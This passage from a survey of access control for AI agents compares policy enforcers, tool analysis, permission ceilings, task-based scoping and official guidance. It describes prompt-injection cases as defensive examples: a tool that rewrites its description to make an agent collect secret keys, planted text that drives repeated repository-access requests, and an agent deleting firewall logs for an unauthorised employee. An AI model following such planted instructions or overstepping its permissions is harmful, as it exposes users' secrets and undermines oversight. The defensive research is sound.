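*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which turns written policies into rules that software enforces. It is the successor to a system called PCAS. An example is the earlier rule against external messages that combine untrusted and sensitive data. A language model translates the English version into Datalog, a language of if-then rules:

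> `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule refuses action `a` if all three conditions on the right are true. Other rules define those conditions, such as the rule that anything that depends on tainted material is also tainted. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action and checks the rules before the action runs. Datalog's restrictions ensure that every check finishes with a definite answer.

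The translation itself has no such guarantee, since the model could leave out a condition or add a rule that nobody requested. FORGE's developers check that every requirement in the English text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Other software can look for rules that contradict or duplicate each other, but it can't always find them all when rules refer to themselves.

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules forbid will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through it and that its records are accurate. This guarantee covers the design, but Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 permission systems they reviewed, including FORGE, had enforcement software that had been proved correct.

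Enforcing written rules can help agents finish their work. FORGE's developers translated hundreds of lines of customer-service rules for an airline and a shop, and tested three frontier models that had the same rules in their instructions. With FORGE, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked something, because the agent received an explanation and could try again. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that PCAS raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%.

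The choice of rules still matters a lot. The developers also used FORGE to enforce two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One copied FIDES, the tracker described earlier, and refused any consequential action once the agent had untrusted text in its context. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

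| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules on requests and targets | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The same program enforced both policies, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under one as under the other. It completed fewer tasks under either policy than under the simple tool filter, so reliable enforcement alone doesn't make a set of rules practical.

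### Finding out what a tool does

Rules about sending data work only if the software can identify which tools send data. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`. Its description mentions only writing a file, but its code also reports the tool's name and the file's size to an outside service. This could be unacceptable to a company with secret code. Yan's method of labelling tools from their descriptions would miss this reporting.

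Adam and colleagues use static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it and considers everything the program might do. The analysis shows that `write_file` can write to the disk and to the network. But it can't determine which folder the tool will use, because the agent supplies the path at run time. A rule such as "write only in the project folder" would therefore have to block the tool completely.

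To avoid this, the tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that touches files or the network. The agent's software sends the limits for each call, and the sandbox enforces them. Static analysis then checks that the developer hasn't left any of these operations outside a sandbox.

The researchers tested this on three programming scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. The combined method made the right decision in all six cases, compared with five for static analysis alone and three for one fixed sandbox around the whole server. The fixed sandbox allowed the agent to publish the key.

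These are early results from a prototype, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each case. The analysis works on tools written in Rust, while many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse. It also can't follow what happens inside a database or another company's web service. Above all, it requires developers to rewrite their tools, and a developer who wants to hide something has no reason to do so. An overseer could refuse any tool that hasn't passed the analysis, but that would currently exclude nearly all tools.

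### Errors that remain

The remaining errors need different remedies:

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | A limit on each purchase when the user meant a limit on the total | Show the user examples of what the policy allows |
| Wrong tool description | `write_file` also contacts an outside service | Analyse the code, or run the tool in a sandbox |
| Untested behaviour | The agent needs a permission only when a release fails | Test rare tasks, and have refusals name the missing permission |
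| Changed tool | An update adds an argument that the policy doesn't check | Repeat the analysis for every release |

Checking for wrong intent is the hardest to automate because software can only compare a policy with something a person has supplied. In MiniScope and ceLLMate, the user supplies this by confirming a permission request. Confirming a request takes much less work than writing rules, but it still depends on the user reading the request carefully.

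When tools change, the main difficulty is repeating the checks, which software does well. Ameur and colleagues' sample had about 15 releases per server in under two years, so an organisation with four servers might have to repeat its checks about 60 times. Few people would do this by hand, but a program could generate a new manifest for each release and request a human review only if the manifest had grown.

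This works only if the organisation can see the code. A provider that runs its own server can change the code without publishing the change. Adam and colleagues would require the server to use special hardware that can prove it is running the code they analysed. A sandbox needs no such proof when the organisation runs the server itself. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that behaves normally until its third use, then changes its description to tell the agent to read a settings file and collect secret keys. A manifest that grants no file access would stop the weather server from reading that file, but the agent could still read it through another server that has access.

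## How can general limits and detailed permissions be combined?

Manifests for separate servers leave gaps between them, so something has to limit the agent as a whole. One way is to set a few general limits as a ceiling that no detailed permission or later approval may exceed. The ceiling rarely changes, while the permissions under it can change with every task. Android's `neverallow` rules and CapScope's limit on a team of helper agents both work roughly this way.

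### Two policies that must agree

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, calls such a ceiling a permissions boundary. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an account can normally perform an operation only if its boundary and its ordinary permissions policy both allow it. If *B* is the set of operations the boundary allows and *P* is the set the policy allows, the account's effective authority is their intersection:

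> *E* = *B* ∩ *P*

A boundary grants no permissions by itself. In one of AWS's examples, a user called Shirley has a boundary that allows everything in the storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Shirley's only permissions policy allows creating user accounts, which belongs to a different service. Shirley can't do anything, because the boundary and the policy have no allowed action in common.

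For a coding agent, the ceiling might allow reading and changing code in all 50 of a developer's repositories, but never deleting one. Software could then write a narrow policy for each task. Suppose the task is to fix repository A and the software makes two mistakes:

| Operation | Ceiling | Policy for this task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change code in A | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
| Change code in B | Allows | Doesn't allow | Blocked |
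| Delete A | Doesn't allow | Allows by mistake | Blocked |
| Change code in C | Allows | Allows by mistake | Goes ahead |

The ceiling makes up for the mistake about deletion but not for the one about C.

Each layer added to an intersection makes the agent safer but less able to finish its work, because it reduces over-grants and increases under-grants. Suppose each of two layers wrongly allows 10% of the operations a task doesn't need and refuses 2% of those it does need. If their errors are independent, together they allow only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the unneeded operations but refuse 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% of the needed ones.

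A boundary also lets an administrator delegate detailed permission decisions. In another of AWS's examples, María lets Zhang create accounts for colleagues, as long as each account has a boundary that María wrote. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the account. Zhang then attaches it and gives the new user, Nikhil, full control of the service that manages accounts. The boundary still prevents Nikhil from creating other users, so María doesn't have to review every permission Zhang grants.

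The exception is that a resource's owner can grant access to it directly, and some of these grants work even if the boundary doesn't include the operation. Nikhil could read a stored secret this way. But María's boundary explicitly forbids access to the company's logs, and no direct grant can override that. A boundary on AWS should therefore explicitly forbid the most dangerous operations instead of just leaving them out.

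### A test of three layers

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, designed a system with three layers for a company's agents:

- **Role ceiling.** This lists the permissions that each department's agents may ever hold.
- **Task classifier.** A language model, separate from the agent, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **Prohibitions.** These break up dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email.

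An agent gets a permission only if all three layers allow it. There are just 15 permissions, and most are broad, such as reading databases or making web requests.

Noyan used an invented software firm, TechCorp, with six departments. A language model wrote 600 tasks that the firm's staff might give an agent, then labelled the permissions each task needed. One person checked 60 of the tasks.

Even the role ceiling was hard to get right. The first version conflicted with the generated tasks 46 times. Three departments routinely received email from outside, but their agents couldn't read it, and Finance couldn't use the issue tracker. Noyan added six entries to a table of only 90 (6 departments × 15 permissions), clarified the company's policy and generated the tasks again, which left 3 conflicts. Part of the drop came from the new tasks, because the clarified policy led the model to generate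 fewer conflicting requests.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) then trained a small classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested the layers on the other 100. Each of the 15 permissions had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, and the weights added up to 31.

| Layers in use | Risk-weighted authority removed | Tasks that lacked a permission they needed |
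|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% includes permissions that the layers removed by mistake, so a better measure is how much unneeded authority was left. With the ceiling and the classifier, the average task kept permissions with a total weight of 4.85, of which 0.53 was unneeded. With the ceiling alone, it kept 22.35, of which about 17 or 18 was unneeded, by subtraction. Fitting permissions to the task therefore removed nearly all the excess, even though the permissions were broad.

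The main drawback is that almost a quarter of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Before the tests, Noyan had decided that, for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At the recommended setting, the classifier's precision was 0.915, but 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, lowered that share to 11% at its standard setting, but its precision was only 0.842.

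When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed allowlist, precision rose to 0.940 and the share of tasks lacking a permission fell to 18%. This was only a trial of the idea, but it suggests that a fixed rule works better than a prediction for some permissions.

Adding the role ceiling to the classifier removed no excess authority. In two tasks, it took away a permission that the task needed. However, every task in the test was a legitimate request. The ceiling would matter most if planted text in a task description caused the classifier to grant too much, which Noyan hasn't tested.

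### When the prohibitions had an effect

The prohibitions changed nothing in the main test because the classifier never granted a combination they forbade. They had exceptions for departments whose normal work required an otherwise forbidden combination. Without those exceptions, the prohibitions removed a permission in 7 of the 100 tasks, and in 6 of those 7 the classifier had correctly granted it.

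Noyan then examined what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, so that each agent held everything its department's ceiling allowed. The prohibitions reduced the risk-weighted authority of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They had no effect on the other three, which held no forbidden combination. In the three affected departments, the prohibitions also blocked legitimate work in 6% of Engineering's tasks, 22% of Security's and 31% of Data and Analytics'.

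The rules blocked so much because they applied to the permissions an agent held rather than to what it did. Every department's agents could read uploaded files, and those in Data and Analytics could also make web requests. One rule forbade that combination, so it removed web requests from every task in the department, including tasks that involved no uploaded file. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair.

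Noyan proposes letting the agent keep both permissions but blocking its use of the second once it has used the first. Software that blocks outgoing messages after an agent has read private data works similarly. Noyan hasn't tested this proposal. It would give less protection against an agent that gets around the checking software, because the agent would still hold both permissions.

The rules and the task labels rarely disagreed, which is unsurprising because both came from the same company policy. The classifier also runs only once, at the start. An agent investigating a fault might learn halfway through that it needs to run code, and this design cannot give it permission at that point.

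### Borrowing authority during a task

Parkinson and colleagues address this problem with a proposal they call elastic least privilege, in which an agent borrows extra authority for short periods. It has three levels:

- **Baseline.** The agent always holds these few permissions, at no cost.
- **Envelope.** The agent can ask to borrow anything in this larger set, which its owner chooses.
- **Ceiling.** The organisation's security team forbids certain operations and combinations, whatever the owner or the agent wants.

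In their example, the ceiling includes the Rule of Two. Once a session has involved both untrusted text and private data, the agent can't publish anything, even after it gives back its access to the private data.

Each loan expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the example. The agent pays for its loans from a budget that refills over time, and it loses everything it has borrowed if the budget runs out. It sees the price of each option in advance and can return a permission early to stop paying. The cost per minute is

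> ρ = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

with one term in the brackets for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* is 1 for a first request and higher if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already present, *s* = 1/(1 − φ). With one of the Rule of Two's three properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses any request that would add the third.

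Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which anyone can write, so the session already has one property and *s* is 1.5.

1. The agent borrows permission to read the code, which costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. It finds the fault after 6 minutes, having spent 9 units.
2. It borrows permission to change the code. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *s* becomes 3, and *h* for this second request is about 1.22. The two permissions now cost 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute.
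3. It finishes 6 minutes later and returns both permissions. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Returning both after 12 minutes would have reduced the total to 144, so about two-thirds of the saving comes from returning the permissions early.

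This is a proposal, and no agent has carried out the task. The numbers come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to illustrate the idea, and they warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result.

They also simulated an attack in which planted text makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. The budget limited it to eight repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, and the software sent the owner a single question about the other 22 requests. However, the ceiling was what prevented the agent from publishing the code. An agent can copy a file in seconds, so a limit on how long it holds a permission may not prevent much harm.

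It's also uncertain whether models would try to save their budget. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested privilege labels, showing a cost for each tool mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. A budget that can run out might have a stronger effect, but their test didn't include one.

If models did respond to prices, they might also choose plans that need less access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a system can grant exactly what a plan needs and still grant too much, because another plan would have needed less. For example, an agent could use the user's own computer to prepare a report, or it could send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. A program that minimises permissions for the second plan won't find the first.

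With the price list, an attacker could block legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget, and a high price could reveal which files are sensitive. Like other rules on combinations, the ceiling also depends on tools being labeled correctly.

### Who maintains each layer?

Layered policies can divide the work of setting permissions between people who know different things. A security team can set the general limits because it knows which actions would be disastrous, but it can't follow every task. An agent's owner knows the agent's job and can limit its permissions to what that job requires. When an agent has hundreds of tasks a day, only software can set permissions for each one.

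| Layer | Who maintains it | If it allows too much | If it allows too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the organisation | Security team, rarely | Mistakes in the lower layers can do more damage | The same work fails for everyone |
| Limit for one role or agent | The agent's owner, when its job changes | An attacker who fools the task layer gains more | Some kinds of task always fail |
| Permissions for one task | Software, every time | The agent has excess authority until the task ends | One task stops, or the agent asks for more |
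| Rules on combinations | Security team, when tools change | Data can leave through permitted calls | Tasks that need the combination fail |

Mistakes in the task layer are likely to be frequent, but each affects only one task, whereas a mistake in the ceiling affects every agent and can last for years. If the ceiling blocks one agent's work, the security team may loosen it for all agents. The ceiling should therefore contain only prohibitions the organisation expects to keep, such as a ban on agents changing their own permissions.

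### Can the layers fail together?

A second layer adds little protection if it makes the same errors as the first. Noyan's ceiling, for example, caught none of the classifier's excess grants. The classifier had learned from tasks written for the same departments, so every excess grant was a permission the department could hold.

Layers can also share a weakness if they rely on the same tool labels or run in the same program. If a proxy checks both the coarse limit and the task's detailed permissions, an agent that gets around the proxy escapes both. It would be safer to put the coarse limit in the provider's token and the detailed permissions in the proxy. For example, a developer could give the agent a GitHub token that covers only two repositories and use the proxy to restrict what the agent may do in them.

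Restrictions can get lost between layers even when every layer works correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the summary and the recipient. But the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

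Agents can also exceed a user's overall limit while each obeys its own. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. If both do so, they buy two items. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. A single agent can also buy twice if a purchase seems to fail and it tries again, possibly at another shop.

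A further layer can limit the agent to what the person instructing it may do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) shows why this is useful with the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them. The agent's own permissions allow the deletion, but the employee's do not. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that would refuse the deletion, because it limits an agent's access to what the user's permissions, the agent's role and the circumstances of the task all allow.

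### Current recommendations

Official and industry guidance now favours layered controls and permissions that change with the task. In joint guidance, the Australian agency and five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend overlapping controls, the narrowest possible privileges, temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and a central check on every request. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges or decide which actions need a person's approval.

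In July 2026, Microsoft recommended giving each agent a permanent identity with a minimal baseline role, and adding permissions only while a specific task needs them. This resembles elastic least privilege without the prices. Microsoft also recommended building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than teams.

Noyan's results support task-based roles, since the departmental ceiling removed much less authority than the classifier did. But they also show how often an agent might need to ask for more permissions. If 23% of tasks lacked a permission, an agent with 100 tasks a day would make at least 23 requests. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command suggests that people would approve many such requests without reading them carefully. Temporary permissions therefore work best if software can grant the harmless ones automatically, within a ceiling.

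The evidence for making every permission as narrow as possible is weaker. Noyan removed most of the excess with 15 broad permissions. A few of them accounted for much of what remained, and permission to read databases alone made up 34% of the risk-weighted excess. Splitting that permission by data sensitivity would probably help more than splitting all 15, and would leave fewer rules to maintain.

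Microsoft also advises every service that receives a call to check the agent's permissions again instead of trusting the software that sent the call. This makes the layers more independent, but a service can only check the limits it receives. In the case of the summary for Alice, a second check by the mail service would find nothing wrong.

Microsoft also recommends reviewing an agent's permissions together, and attacks that exploit the lethal trifecta are good evidence for doing so. Noyan's blocked tasks suggest that the review should lead to rules on what the agent does during a session, because removing permissions in advance can stop a lot of legitimate work.

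The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Of these recommendations, only this one would limit the damage even if every permission were wrong. But it would also rule out much of what organisations want agents for, and the agencies note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence.
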